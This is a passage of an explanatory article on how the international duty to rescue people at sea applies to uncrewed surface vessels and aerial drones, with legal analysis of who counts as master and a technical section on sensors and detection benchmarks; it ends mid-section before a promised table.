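# The duty to rescue at sea and autonomous vessels that meet people in distress

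## The duty to rescue at sea

The duty to rescue at sea is a rule of international law that requires the master of a ship (the person in command) to help anyone found at sea in danger of being lost. Four treaties contain the duty in some form, and lawyers also regard it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The drafters assumed a captain on board, with a crew who could be sent out in a boat. Companies, navies and coastguards now also run aerial drones and uncrewed vessels, which are surface craft with nobody aboard, steered by software, a remote operator or both. These craft also meet people in distress, often while doing another job.

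An uncrewed survey boat might be mapping the seabed, with a week of work left and a client waiting for the data, when its camera shows a rubber dinghy low in the water with perhaps forty people in it. Nobody in the dinghy has called on the radio or fired a flare. The operator watching the picture is 2,000 km away in a remote operations centre, where the company monitors and controls its boats. The survey boat has no cabin, ladder or drinking water. The operator could mark the dinghy as an obstacle, steer round it and keep to the schedule. If the operator has command of the boat and so counts as its master, the treaties settle most of what has to happen next.

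### Deaths at sea

Dinghies like that one sink often. The International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency, counted 2,292 people who died or went missing while trying to reach Europe by sea between January and 15 September 2026, up from 1,999 in the same months of 2025 (王, Xinhua, *国际移民组织：经海路抵欧移民和难民显著减少*, 2026; rounded in Associated Press, *Fewer migrants are reaching Europe by sea but more people are dying*, 2026). Of the 2026 total, 996 were on the central Mediterranean crossing to Italy, 879 on the Atlantic and western Mediterranean routes to Spain, and 417 on the eastern Mediterranean route to Greece (王, 2026).

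Arrivals fell by 39% over the same period, to just under 60,000. There was roughly one recorded death for every 26 arrivals, compared with one for every 49 a year earlier. Leaving out everyone whom coastguards intercepted or turned back makes the ratio overstate the risk of a single crossing, while unwitnessed sinkings make it understate the risk. IOM warns that the real toll may be higher.

Vedomosti's *Число погибших мигрантов при попытке попасть в Европу морем выросло на 20%* (2026) put the death toll on sea routes to Europe at 2,500 for January to September, up by almost a fifth. On 4 December, The Sun Nigeria's *Over 870 migrants died, disappeared on West Africa sea route in 2026* (2026) reported IOM's latest count for that route. EMN Belgium's *The IOM reports nearly 8.000 migrant deaths or disappearances worldwide in 2025* gives IOM's count for the whole of 2025 as about 7,900 deaths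 and disappearances on land and at sea, including 3,400 on sea routes to Europe. These figures cover only migrants, but fishing crews, merchant sailors and people on yachts also die at sea, and the same duty protects them.

Commercial ships take part in some rescues at sea. On 5 April 2026, a boat with about 120 people aboard capsized after leaving Tajoura in Libya, and more than 80 went missing. A merchant vessel helped rescue the 32 survivors, according to an IOM statement on ReliefWeb (2026).

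### Origins

In 1880, in *Scaramanga v Stamp*, English judges considered a rescue that conflicted with a contract. A steamer carrying wheat had left its route to help a disabled ship, then towed it for a fee, ran aground and was lost. As the lawyer Halog recounts in *(No) Help in Sight?*, Chief Justice Cockburn held that the law should not penalise someone who goes to the aid of others at sea, for example for then failing to deliver on time. This protection covered only the saving of life, so the steamer's owner had to pay for the wheat.

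A treaty followed in 1910, when Article 11 of the Brussels convention on assistance and salvage obliged every master to help anybody found at sea in danger of being lost, "even though an enemy". Most of the convention dealt with money. A salvor could earn up to the value of the property saved, but Halog points out that the convention offered no comparable reward for saving people. The wording passed into later treaties, and the text in the 1958 Convention on the High Seas was almost the same as the article now in force. Later, in the Italian trial over the *Cap Anamur*, a German aid ship, the court in Agrigento called the duty so fundamental that two states may not set it aside even by a treaty between themselves.

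### The four treaties

The broadest of the four treaties is the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which sets out the general duty in Article 98. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is responsible for the other three. IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974* (1974), known as SOLAS, gives the working rules for masters in chapter V, regulation 33, usually written V/33. IMO's *1979 International Convention on Maritime Search and Rescue* (1979) organises the rescue services ashore; IMO (1998) amended its technical annex. The 1989 International Convention on Salvage keeps the old Brussels rule in Article 10.

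| Provision | Who carries the duty | Trigger | What they must do | What excuses them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCLOS 98(1)(a) | The flag State, which must impose it on its masters | A person found at sea in danger of being lost | Render assistance | Serious danger to ship, crew or passengers |
| UNCLOS 98(1)(b) | As above | News that people in distress need help | Go to their rescue with all possible speed | Serious danger, or more than one may reasonably expect of the master |
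| UNCLOS 98(1)(c) | As above | A collision | Help the other ship and everyone on it; where possible, give the ship's name, port of registry and next port of call | Serious danger |
| UNCLOS 98(2) | Coastal States | None: the duty is permanent | Promote an adequate and effective search and rescue service, with neighbours where needed | None stated |
| SOLAS V/33 | The master | Information from any source that people are in distress, if the ship is in a position to help | Go with all speed; if possible, tell the people or the rescue service | Inability, or special circumstances that make going unreasonable or unnecessary |
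| Search and Rescue Convention | States and their rescue services | Information that someone is, or appears to be, in distress | Take urgent steps to get help to them | No general excuse; states build up services "as they are able" |
| Salvage Convention, Article 10 | The master, with states bound to enforce it | A person in danger of being lost at sea | Render assistance | Serious danger to the vessel and those on it |

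Under UNCLOS, the flag State, which is the country where a ship is registered and whose law governs it, "shall require" its masters to act. In practice the burden falls on the master, as Coito (2021) observes in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. A master who sails past a sinking boat therefore answers to national law, and the penalty depends on the country. In Britain, a master who breaks the first paragraph of SOLAS regulation V/33 commits a crime and, if convicted on indictment, can be fined, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. The rule covers British ships anywhere and most foreign ships in British waters, according to the Cranston Inquiry's *Legal Framework* (2025), a paper for the public inquiry into the sinking of a migrant dinghy in the English Channel in November 2021.

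Article 10(3) of the Salvage Convention frees a ship's owner from liability if the master breaches the duty to rescue. This made sense when the owner was in an office and the master alone decided what the ship did, but it fits less well when the owner chose the software that steers an uncrewed vessel past people in distress.

The Search and Rescue Convention adds no separate duty for a passing merchant ship. IMO's text leaves vessels' obligations and rights under other treaties unchanged, so the survey boat's own duty must come from the other three treaties.

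### What sets the duty off

UNCLOS has two different triggers for the duty to rescue. Paragraph (a) covers a person "found at sea in danger of being lost". Halog takes this to mean that an experienced sailor would have reasonable grounds to expect loss of life. Paragraph (b) covers people in distress whom the master has heard about. In search and rescue, "distress" means there is reasonable certainty that people face grave and imminent danger and need immediate help.

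If a ship's camera shows people in distress and the only person watching is on another continent, paragraph (b) applies, because the picture is information that people need help. One could argue that the ship has not "found" them because no one on board saw them, but that would do little to release an operator from the duty to rescue.

SOLAS closes most of the remaining gap. Until 1 July 2006, the master's duty under V/33 began on receiving "a signal" that people were in distress. IMO's *Resolution MSC.153(78)* (2004) replaced "a signal" with "information". The older wording still circulates, for example in the Cranston Inquiry's paper, and a reader might conclude from it that a dinghy sending no signal does not trigger the duty. Under the current text the information can come "from any source", so there is no obvious reason to exclude a video feed or the output of a detection program. It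 is harder to decide whether a particular image shows distress, which is a question of fact.

Article 98 is in the part of UNCLOS on the high seas, but the Cranston Inquiry's paper reports general agreement that the duty to rescue applies everywhere, because paragraph (a) refers to any person found "at sea". Heidar, a judge at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, says the duty applies in territorial waters, straits, archipelagic waters and exclusive economic zones as well as on the high seas, and covers all vessels, including private ships and warships.

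### What excuses a master

Serious danger is the older of the two excuses. Under UNCLOS the danger may be to the ship, the crew or the passengers. If a vessel has no one aboard, its master can plead only danger to the ship. This is a weaker excuse than danger to a crew, though UNCLOS does not rank them.

The other excuse depends on what one may reasonably expect of the master, and in UNCLOS it applies only to paragraph (b), the duty to travel to people in distress. Halog gives the example of a ship several days away while other vessels are much closer. Nobody could reasonably expect that ship to turn round, though the answer might change if it were the only one available.

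Lawyers disagree about how far this second excuse applies to a ship without a crew. Some argue that one cannot reasonably expect such a ship to rescue anyone, since nobody is aboard to pull people out of the water or look after them. Halog disagrees, arguing that the flag State owes due diligence, meaning all necessary and appropriate measures, and that a duty to rescue would be empty if owners could escape it by building ships that cannot rescue. Halog concludes that reading the treaty in good faith implies a duty to prepare for rescues with equipment, supplies and procedures. Halog argues that the remaining obstacle is cost, which does not outweigh lives.

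The argument is persuasive about incentives but weaker as a reading of the text. Article 98 does not mention equipment, and V/33 binds a master whose ship "is in a position to be able to provide assistance", which suggests that some ships are not. The other side also goes too far, because the excuse in UNCLOS, "in so far as", is a matter of degree. A survey boat that cannot lift anyone out of the water can still report the dinghy's position, stay near it and keep the camera on it, and being unable to lift people does not excuse it from doing so. None of the four treaties lists a late survey as an excuse. An operator could argue that the delay made helping "unreasonable", but would then have to defend in writing the claim that a delivery date outweighed forty lives.

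### Not going, and being released

Under V/33, a master who is unable to go, or who considers it unreasonable or unnecessary, must enter the reason in the log-book. The same sentence clumsily adds that the master does this "taking into account the recommendation of the Organization" to inform the search and rescue service. A lawyer could read that wording as making the report to the service advisory. The safe reading, which also serves the people in the water, is that the master must both log the reason and tell the rescue service, so that it can send someone else. An uncrewed vessel needs the same record of a human decision, wherever its log is kept. If software steers the vessel around a dinghy and nobody makes a decision, nobody can give the reason that V/33 requires.

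A master who has taken up the duty cannot simply judge that enough has been done. IMO's regulation lays down how it ends, and the mechanism starts with requisition. The master of the ship in distress, or the search and rescue service, may pick one or more of the ships that answered the alert, after consulting their masters as far as possible. A requisitioned ship must keep going with all speed. Release then comes in one of two ways:

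- The master learns that other ships have been requisitioned and are complying, and that their own ship has not been.
- The people in distress, the rescue service, or the master of another ship that has reached them, tells the master that help is no longer necessary. This also frees a ship already under requisition.

Suppose the survey boat's operator reports the dinghy, and the rescue service requisitions a freighter an hour away. Once the operator hears that the freighter is on its way and that nobody has requisitioned the survey boat, the duty under V/33 ends and the mapping can resume. If the rescue service only acknowledges the report, the duty continues. Sending a report does not release a master, and neither does seeing another ship on the radar, because that ship's master may not know about the dinghy. The owner is not among those who can release a master either, and SOLAS separately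 bars owners from restricting a master's safety decisions.

The 2004 resolution added a paragraph requiring governments to cooperate so that the master can hand over survivors with as little further detour as possible, provided that this does not put more lives at risk. The government responsible for the search and rescue region has the main responsibility for ensuring this cooperation. While survivors are aboard, the master must treat them with humanity, within the ship's capabilities and limitations.

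### Migrants and sailors

The same resolution amended V/33 so that the duty applies regardless of people's nationality or status, or the circumstances in which the ship finds them. The Search and Rescue Convention has a matching rule for states, and UNCLOS has the same effect because it refers to "any person". Forty people without passports in an overloaded dinghy have the same claim to help from the survey boat as the crew of a capsized racing yacht, even if they paid a smuggler or set out in a boat that could not have completed the journey. An operator does not meet the duty by treating the sighting as a matter for border police and sailing on.

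In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, issued a revised guide to rescuing refugees and migrants at sea (UNHCR, 2026).

### Rescue coordination centres and places of safety

The operator should call a rescue coordination centre, the national office that receives distress alerts and directs the response in its search and rescue region. States agree the boundaries of these regions and notify IMO. In the English Channel, the British and French regions meet along the boundary between the two countries' territorial seas.

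The Cranston Inquiry's paper sets out what the Search and Rescue Convention requires of a rescue coordination centre. Trained staff with a working knowledge of English must be on duty around the clock. They assess each report, decide how serious the emergency is, and plan the response. They must also have ready access to the position, course and speed of vessels in the area that might help, and know how to contact them. A centre may therefore call on the survey boat before its operator has noticed anything. The call has to reach the remote operations centre, because nobody on the boat will answer a radio.

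The search continues, where practicable, until all reasonable hope of rescuing survivors has passed. The centre also starts looking for somewhere to land them. This must be a place of safety, where their lives are no longer under threat, they can meet their basic needs, and the rescue ends. Under IMO's 2004 resolution, the government in whose region the ship recovered the survivors is responsible for providing one within a reasonable time.

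### Ways of running a ship without a crew

How much of this a person can do from ashore depends on how autonomous the vessel is. Coito describes the four degrees of autonomy that IMO used when it reviewed its treaties for obstacles to autonomous ships. In the first, seafarers aboard use automated aids such as an autopilot. In the second, someone elsewhere controls the ship but seafarers remain on board. The third is remote control with nobody aboard. In the fourth, the ship's operating system decides what to do by itself.

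Only the last two are uncrewed, and many real craft fall between them. Under remote control, a person gives the steering commands. Under supervised autonomy, software steers while a person watches, perhaps over several vessels at once, and can take over. Under full autonomy, the software steers with no one watching. The survey boat could move through all three in one afternoon if the operator steered it out of harbour, let the software run the survey lines, and then lost the satellite link as the dinghy came into view.

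Coito concluded that the duty to assist applies to a remote operator, but found no such duty yet for a fully autonomous ship because the technology was not mature enough to establish one. Coito also left open who, if anyone, would count as the master of a fully autonomous ship. This analysis was written five years before IMO adopted its safety code for autonomous ships (the MASS Code) in May 2026. The code is not yet mandatory.

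## Working out which duties bind a particular craft

An operator can work out which duties bind a craft before it leaves port, by answering four questions:

1. Is it a ship, an aircraft, or only equipment belonging to another ship?
2. Who is its master or pilot?
3. Does it work commercially or for a State?
4. Which instruments cover a craft of its size and use?

The duties that bind a craft can change with its owner and use. If a navy buys the survey boat and uses it only for naval work, SOLAS regulation V/33 stops applying to it, but the general duty in UNCLOS still applies.

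### Ship, aircraft or equipment

UNCLOS does not define "ship", and Petrig (2021), in *Unmanned offender and enforcer vessels and the multi-dimensional concept of 'ship'*, argues that there is no single answer to whether uncrewed craft are ships. The craft vary too much. The *Falco*, a Finnish car ferry that has sailed under autonomous control, looks like any other ferry, while the Wave Glider, a three-metre craft that runs on wave and solar energy, looks more like a surfboard. UNCLOS also uses the word "ship" in many provisions with different purposes, so Petrig considers each provision separately. An uncrewed boat can be the victim of piracy, because the definition of piracy covers attacks on property. It is harder to call one a pirate ship, because the ship's "crew or the passengers" must commit the act.

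Petrig writes about crime at sea, but the method also suits rescue. Article 98 is meant to get help to people who may drown, and a craft that can notice them, report them and stay close can serve that purpose to some degree. That is a good reason to count the survey boat as a ship. A drifting sensor buoy can't go to anyone, so calling it a ship would achieve little. The Wave Glider falls somewhere between the two.

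The other treaties are easier to apply to a 7-metre boat, which fits the definitions in both Chapter V of SOLAS and the Salvage Convention. Chapter V defines the ships it covers as "any ship, vessel or craft irrespective of type and purpose", and the Salvage Convention covers any ship or craft, or any structure capable of navigation.

Under the component theory, an uncrewed craft that forms an integral part of a larger ship has no separate legal status and shares that of the ship. If the crew of a research ship lowers a small boat for an afternoon, steers it from the bridge and hoists it back in, the ship's master is responsible for what the boat finds. A boat that leaves by itself for a month and reports to an office ashore is hard to describe as a component of any ship. The theory does not draw a clear line between these cases, so the operator should record who launches the craft, who controls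 it and who recovers it.

### Who counts as the master

Some lawyers doubt that the duty to rescue still applies when a ship has no crew. Under Article 98, the flag State must impose the duty on "the master of a ship", so if there is no master, the State has nobody to impose it on. Applying the phrase to a shore-based controller means reasoning by analogy. Coito quotes the maritime lawyer Van Hooydonk, who objects that a controller's task is not entirely the same as a master's and that international lawyers tend to frown on such analogies. The objection is strongest in criminal cases, because a judge should hesitate to imprison someone for breaking a rule addressed to somebody else.

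The usual reply is that whoever commands a ship is its master, wherever that person sits. The international convention on seafarers' training defines a master as "the person having command of a ship". Pritchett, whose article Coito relies on, points out that the remote operator sets the speed, chooses the course and can decide whether to stop for people in need. Klein calls such an operator the "functional equivalent" of a master. Coito also cites the collision regulations, which describe a vessel as "not under command" when exceptional circumstances leave it unable to manoeuvre as the rules require. Coito infers that a remotely steered boat that manoeuvres normally must be under somebody's command. This argument is clever but weak, because the phrase in the regulations concerns whether a vessel can get out of the way and has little to do with who gives the orders.

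Veal and Tsimplis, whom Petrig cites, offer a better test. They define the master as the person with the highest authority over the ship's navigation, who can be a remote controller. They doubt that someone who programs a voyage in advance and then cannot influence it is a master. On this view, the main question is whether a person can intervene while the boat is under way. The survey boat's operator easily meets this test because they can take the controls when the dinghy appears.

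For a craft that nobody can override, Allen has asked whether the programmers might be its master, and others have suggested that the vessel might be its own master. Neither idea helps much in practice, because a programmer may have changed jobs years before the vessel meets people in distress, and a court cannot imprison a vessel. The argument that the duty lapses, as it applies to individuals, therefore probably succeeds for this kind of craft.

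A flag State cannot rely on the absence of a master to avoid its duty under Article 98 of UNCLOS. Article 94 requires every flag State to ensure that each of its ships is in the charge of a properly qualified master. A State that registers a ship without one has already broken that rule, and it would be strange if the breach also released it from Article 98. Halog's argument that the flag State owes due diligence leads to the same result, because the State has to make somebody responsible before the boat sails.

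### The remote master in the MASS Code

IMO has since decided in favour of allowing a remote master. The MASS Code, in the annexes to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), provides that a human master, on board or at a remote operations centre, should be responsible for the ship whatever its mode of operation and should have the means to intervene. Several people may serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time, and each handover should give the incoming master enough time to understand the situation. The master should receive the ship's alerts at all times.

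Under the Code, software can be an "agent" that carries out control actions, but not the master. For the ships the Code covers, this answers the question Coito left open in 2021, though only as a recommendation.

It is less clear how much a master may delegate. The main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records the committee's view that the Code needed no separate provisions on delegation "at this stage". A master might let software discard camera detections below some confidence level, or leave the first look to a junior watchkeeper who is watching eight boats on screen. The Code keeps the master responsible in both cases, but it does not list the decisions the master must make in person. An operator would be wise to draw up its own list and include the decision to pass people by.

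Under the Code, the master should be physically on board if there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally, this provision means that a crewless cargo ship departs from the Code as soon as it takes a survivor aboard. The drafters presumably had crew and visiting technicians in mind, since the stated reason for the provision is the safety of "personnel and operations" and the Code has a separate chapter on search and rescue. No sensible flag State would treat the provision as grounds for leaving people in the water, but an operator should get written confirmation of this before the ship sails, so that it isn't disputed during a rescue.

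### When the master works abroad

A flag State has more difficulty enforcing its laws against a remote master abroad than against a captain on the bridge. Petrig explains that the flag State of a conventional ship has jurisdiction over the vessel and everyone aboard. If the master works from a remote operations centre in another country, the flag State keeps full authority over the boat but very little over the master. Its laws generally apply only in its own territory and on its own ships. States extend some laws to their nationals abroad, but sparingly, and the master will often be a national of another country. The flag State also cannot make an arrest at the centre unless the local government agrees.

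Britain's threat of prison for masters who ignore people in distress means less to one whose desk is in a country that won't cooperate.

Petrig considers making a vessel's nationality depend on its master working inside the flag State. An international rule to this effect would limit each State's freedom to set its own conditions for registration, but Petrig finds it difficult to see how a flag State can otherwise exercise the effective control over its ships that Article 94 requires. A flag State could also adopt the condition without a treaty. A weaker alternative would be to approve a remote control centre only if its host government has agreed to help with investigations.

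### Aerial drones

Article 98(1) does not apply directly to an aerial drone, because it concerns the master of a ship. The omission looks deliberate, since UNCLOS names aircraft where the drafters wanted to include them, as in the articles on piracy. But if a ship launches and controls a drone, whatever the drone films is information that has reached the ship, and the ship's master has to act on it.

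For a drone that takes off from land, the closest equivalent is an annex to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for the subject, publishes the search and rescue rules as ICAO's *Annex 12* (2024). South Africa has a national version of the rule for pilots who observe distress. Under the regulations to the *South African Maritime and Aeronautical Search and Rescue Act, 2002* (2002), a pilot-in-command who sees another aircraft or a vessel in distress must do the following, if possible and unless it seems unreasonable or unnecessary:

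- keep the craft in sight until compelled to leave, or until the rescue authorities advise that this is no longer necessary;
- determine its position.

Annex 12 also requires the pilot to report the sighting and follow the instructions given in reply. The pilot does not have to land on the water, so an aerial drone can do everything the rule requires of a pilot in a cockpit.

The definitions suggest that the rule covers remotely piloted aircraft. The bill put before the Parliament of South Africa (2002) to bring Annex 12 into national law defines an aircraft as any machine supported in the atmosphere by the reactions of the air, other than reactions against the earth's surface. This definition includes drones but not hovercraft, and it does not mention anyone aboard. ICAO likewise defines a pilot-in-command by who has command of the flight. A remote pilot watching live video also "observes"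 a sinking boat in the ordinary sense of the word. All this is inference, and a national aviation authority might disagree, particularly about small drones. The inference fails for an aircraft that flies itself and stores pictures that nobody looks at until it lands, because no pilot has observed anything.

Even on the generous reading, the rule has gaps. The South African wording covers an aircraft or a vessel in distress, and a lawyer could argue that a swimmer whose boat has already sunk is neither. ICAO's standards also affect pilots only through national law, and a government may notify ICAO that its own rules differ. The largest gap is that Article 3 of the Chicago Convention excludes State aircraft, including those used in military, customs and police services. A drone that a border agency flies to look for migrant boats will usually be a State aircraft, in which case Annex 12 does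 not bind its pilot.

(Anyone drafting procedures from an older copy of Annex 12 should check section 5.7, on pilots who intercept a distress transmission. ICAO replaced it with effect from 26 November 2026.)

### The State behind the drone

The State that operates the drone may still have duties where no rule binds the pilot. The main one is the coastal State's duty to promote a rescue service, under UNCLOS Article 98(2) and the Search and Rescue Convention. The 1998 amendments, in the English text that accompanies Indonesia's *Peraturan Presiden No 30 Tahun 2012* (2012), define the service as one that uses "public and private resources including cooperating aircraft, vessels and other craft". A government drone is a public resource. The convention's preamble, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *International Convention on Maritime Search and Rescue, 1979* (1986), also refers to arrangements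 for "coast watching". A government could hardly maintain that its rescue service knew nothing about a dinghy that its border agency had been filming for an hour. But the duty is to run a working service, and it does not personally oblige the drone's pilot to stay overhead.

Human rights law also binds the State rather than the pilot. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life of everyone within a State's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Whether a State has jurisdiction over people in a dinghy on the high seas is disputed. The UN Human Rights Committee took a wide view of jurisdiction in *A.S. and others v Italy*, a case about a sinking in 2013 that killed more than 200 people. The boat was in Malta's search and rescue region, but people aboard had telephoned the Italian rescue centre, which stayed involved, and an Italian navy ship was nearby.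 The committee found that these facts, together with Italy's duties under the rescue treaties, created a "special relationship of dependency" that brought the victims within Italian jurisdiction.

The European Court of Human Rights was more cautious in *S.S. and Others v Italy* in 2025, holding that Italy did not have jurisdiction over people in a 2017 incident off Libya, although the rescue centre in Rome had alerted ships to their boat. A State whose drone only films a boat, with no contact between the pilot and the people below, is less involved than Italy was in either case. The right to life is therefore a strong basis for a duty when the dinghy is in the State's own territorial sea, but a contested one on the high seas, where it gets stronger as the State takes on more of the response.

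### Commercial and State craft

Several of the written rescue rules exempt State vessels. Chapter V of SOLAS does not bind warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service, and only encourages them to act consistently with it. The Salvage Convention does not apply to State-owned non-commercial vessels that enjoy immunity, unless their government decides otherwise. The MASS Code has an exemption much like the one in SOLAS.

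Article 98 of UNCLOS has no such exemption, and Coito writes that the duty applies in the same way to commanding officers in the US Navy and Coast Guard. Immunity prevents a foreign coastguard from boarding a warship or prosecuting its captain, but the captain still has the duty, and the flag State has to enforce it through its own naval law and orders.

It is also unclear whether a naval drone boat can be a warship. UNCLOS Article 29 requires a warship to be under the command of an officer and "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". Petrig reports disagreement over whether the officer and crew must be on board. McKenzie thinks the definition appears to require this, and McLaughlin leans the same way, while Heintschel von Heinegg would accept remote operators under military discipline. Petrig would decide case by case, based on the requirement's purpose, which is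 to keep belligerent rights in the hands of forces responsible to the flag State.

The dispute over whether a drone boat is a warship has little effect on the duty to rescue in peacetime. A drone boat that doesn't meet the definition is still a ship that a State operates, and Article 98 covers both warships and other State-operated ships. In an armed conflict, the Second Geneva Convention adds duties towards the shipwrecked.

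Contractors can make it harder to tell State craft from commercial craft. The exemptions in SOLAS and the Code cover a vessel that a government owns or operates and that is used "only" for non-commercial government service. A survey boat that a company owns and runs is commercial, even if the company sells the data to a navy. If the navy owns the boat and hires civilians to steer it on naval work, the exemptions apply. A government boat loses them if it takes paid survey jobs between patrols.

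### What the MASS Code covers

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code by resolution MSC.595(111), which invites governments to give effect to the Code from 1 July 2026. Because the Code is not mandatory, a flag State may ignore it, follow it as guidance, or make it binding on the owner through national law or a condition of approval. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) states that autonomous ships will also have to comply with SOLAS and the other mandatory instruments, so an owner cannot use the Code as a substitute for regulation V/33.

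The Code covers cargo ships to which chapter I of SOLAS applies, and their remote operations centres, where the flag State's maritime authority considers complying with the other instruments "impracticable or insufficient". Chapter I is much narrower than chapter V. It excludes cargo ships below 500 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume), fishing vessels and pleasure yachts, and it generally applies to international voyages. The survey boat is therefore far too small for the Code, but regulation V/33 still applies to it. An operator who checks only the Code could wrongly conclude that no IMO rule on rescue applies.

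The Code also excludes passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, and the warships and government vessels already described. According to Coito, naval forces have been the "prime mover" of this technology, so these exclusions cover a large share of the craft likely to meet people in distress. The IMO resolution invites governments to apply the Code "as far as practicable" to craft below 500 gross tonnage. A flag State that wants its survey boats to have a named human master can use that invitation now.

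### The timetable to a binding code

Governments are due to gather evidence from using the voluntary Code, in what IMO calls an experience-building phase, and to start drafting the mandatory version in 2028. IMO expects to adopt the mandatory version by 1 July 2030, through a new chapter of SOLAS, and to bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

The 2032 date for entry into force may slip. Several delegations told the working group in May that the timetable appeared unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept it, while accepting that the 2030 target for adoption might need review. IMO records that the group also ran out of time to discuss how the experience-building phase should work, so the committee postponed that discussion to its next session.

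IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists the session's dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so it has no outcome as of 5 December. The draft instructions for its working group include designing the phase, a reporting template and a data repository. If the template has no field for encounters with people in distress, IMO will draft a binding code with little evidence of how uncrewed ships behave in such encounters.

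### Four craft compared

The table assumes peacetime, a cargo ship above 500 gross tonnage on an international voyage, a drone that takes off from land, and a flag State that has joined the treaties.

| | Crewless cargo ship | 7-metre survey boat | Border agency's drone | Navy drone boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship, aircraft or equipment? | Ship | Ship, unless a larger ship launches and controls it | Aircraft | Ship, or equipment of its parent ship; warship status disputed |
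| Master or pilot | A human master, who may be at a remote operations centre | The remote operator with command; doubtful if nobody can intervene | The remote pilot | The officer in command, ashore or on the parent ship |
| Commercial or State? | Commercial | Commercial | State | State |
| What applies | UNCLOS 98(1) through flag State law; SOLAS V/33; Salvage Convention, Article 10; the MASS Code as a recommendation | UNCLOS 98(1) through flag State law; SOLAS V/33; Salvage Convention, Article 10 | The State's own duties under UNCLOS 98(2) and the Search and Rescue Convention; the right to life where the State has jurisdiction; national law and agency orders | UNCLOS 98(1) and customary law, through naval law and orders |
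| What does not | None of the main rescue rules is excluded | The MASS Code, unless the flag State extends it to small craft | UNCLOS 98(1); SOLAS V/33; Annex 12, if the drone is in police or customs service; the MASS Code | SOLAS V/33, except as encouragement; the Salvage Convention, unless the State opts in; the MASS Code |

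## Detecting people in the water and small boats

Under SOLAS V/33, a master's duty begins with information that people are in distress. An uncrewed vessel has to get that information through a sensor or by radio. A person treading water has only their head and sometimes their shoulders above the surface, and the visible part of a loaded dinghy is a low rubber tube with people sitting on it. Both are wet and can be lower than the waves around them, which makes them hard to detect with any sensor a boat is likely to carry.

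### What each sensor picks up

Radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes. Steel hulls return strong echoes, while rubber, fibreglass and human bodies return weak ones. Waves return echoes too, and the filter that removes them from the screen can also remove the echo from a dinghy.

Owners can make small boats easier to detect. In August 2022 a US Coast Guard cutter with a crew of 21 collided with a 23-foot (7-metre) boat off Puerto Rico. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, blamed a poor lookout. According to the NTSB's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat*, the agency also encouraged owners of small boats to fit radar reflectors and simple transponders for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts a vessel's identity and position. This advice is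 sensible for anglers, but the passengers in a smuggler's dinghy don't choose its equipment, and the smuggler has good reason to avoid detection.

Visible-light cameras give the most detail but need daylight and clear air. Marques, Escribano Macias and Angeloudis (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue*, prefer thermal cameras, which record heat. The sea surface has a fairly even temperature, so a person appears as a bright blob, and wave crests and sun glare cause less confusion. However, thermal cameras have lower resolution, and other warm-blooded animals at the surface also appear as blobs.

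When either camera is mounted on a small boat, it sits so low that waves can hide a swimmer. From 2 metres above the water, the line of sight to a swimmer 200 metres away drops less than a centimetre per metre, so a half-metre wave crest anywhere in the last 30 metres or so is enough to hide the swimmer's head. The head may then show for only a second at a time, and software that ignores brief flashes because most of them are glints on the water will ignore it too. An aerial drone looking straight down avoids this problem.

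A microphone can pick up a whistle or a shout in calm weather if the wind and the vessel's own motor aren't too loud. An underwater microphone can pick up an outboard engine at some distance, but it picks up nothing from the dinghies most likely to need help, those whose engines have failed.

Distress radio can remove the need to search. An emergency beacon sends its signal by satellite to the rescue services, usually with a position, and a marine VHF radio can send a digital alert to every equipped vessel in range. The survey boat can receive VHF alerts directly, but beacon alerts will usually reach it through a rescue coordination centre. Many people in dinghies have only mobile phones, which work near the coast, or sometimes a satellite phone.

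Carrying several sensors helps less than expected because they tend to fail together. Rough weather, when people are most likely to be in the water, fills the radar screen with wave echoes, hides heads from the cameras and drowns out shouting.

### What a benchmark score means

Researchers often test detection software for drones on SeaDronesSee, a public collection of more than 54,000 video frames of people and boats on open water, filmed from heights of 5 to 260 metres. They usually report average precision. The software draws a box around each object it finds, and a box typically counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Average precision combines the share of real objects found with the share of boxes that were correct, over a range of confidence settings.

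This measure penalizes the same position error more heavily on small targets. If a swimmer fills a box of 10 by 10 pixels and the software draws its box 3 pixels too far right and 3 too low, the overlap is 32%. The swimmer counts as missed and the box counts as a false alarm, though it would be accurate enough for a rescuer. The same error on a boat that fills 100 by 100 pixels leaves an overlap of 89%.

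Average precision also overstates performance at sea, because test pictures usually contain something to find, whereas a camera at sea films empty water for days. Software can score well on the pictures and still raise an intolerable number of false alarms on a real voyage. An operator choosing a system needs to know what share of people it finds at a given distance, in a given sea and light, and how many false alarms it raises per hour, neither of which average precision measures.

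### Height and coverage

As a drone climbs, its camera covers more water, but each person fills fewer pixels. Marques and colleagues calculated this trade-off for a thermal camera with 640 by 512 pixels, pointing straight down. They used Johnson's criteria, a rule from night-vision research that relates the chance of detecting an object to the number of "cycles", or pairs of pixels, across it.

They treat a person in the water as a target half a metre across. If each pixel covers *g* metres of water, the number of cycles is *n* = 0.5 / 2*g*. Detection reaches 50% at 0.75 cycles. With *r* = *n* / 0.75, the standard formula is:

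P(detection) = *r*^(2.7 + 0.7*r*) / (1 + *r*^(2.7 + 0.7*r*))

The chance of finding someone in a single glance is this probability multiplied by the chance that the person is in view. For the second part, Marques and colleagues started with a reported position that could be 800 metres out, the error they expected from observers judging distance through binoculars. They simulated 20 minutes of drift in strong Mediterranean winds and currents, which gave a search area 1,200 metres square. With a lens covering 45 degrees, the method gives these figures:

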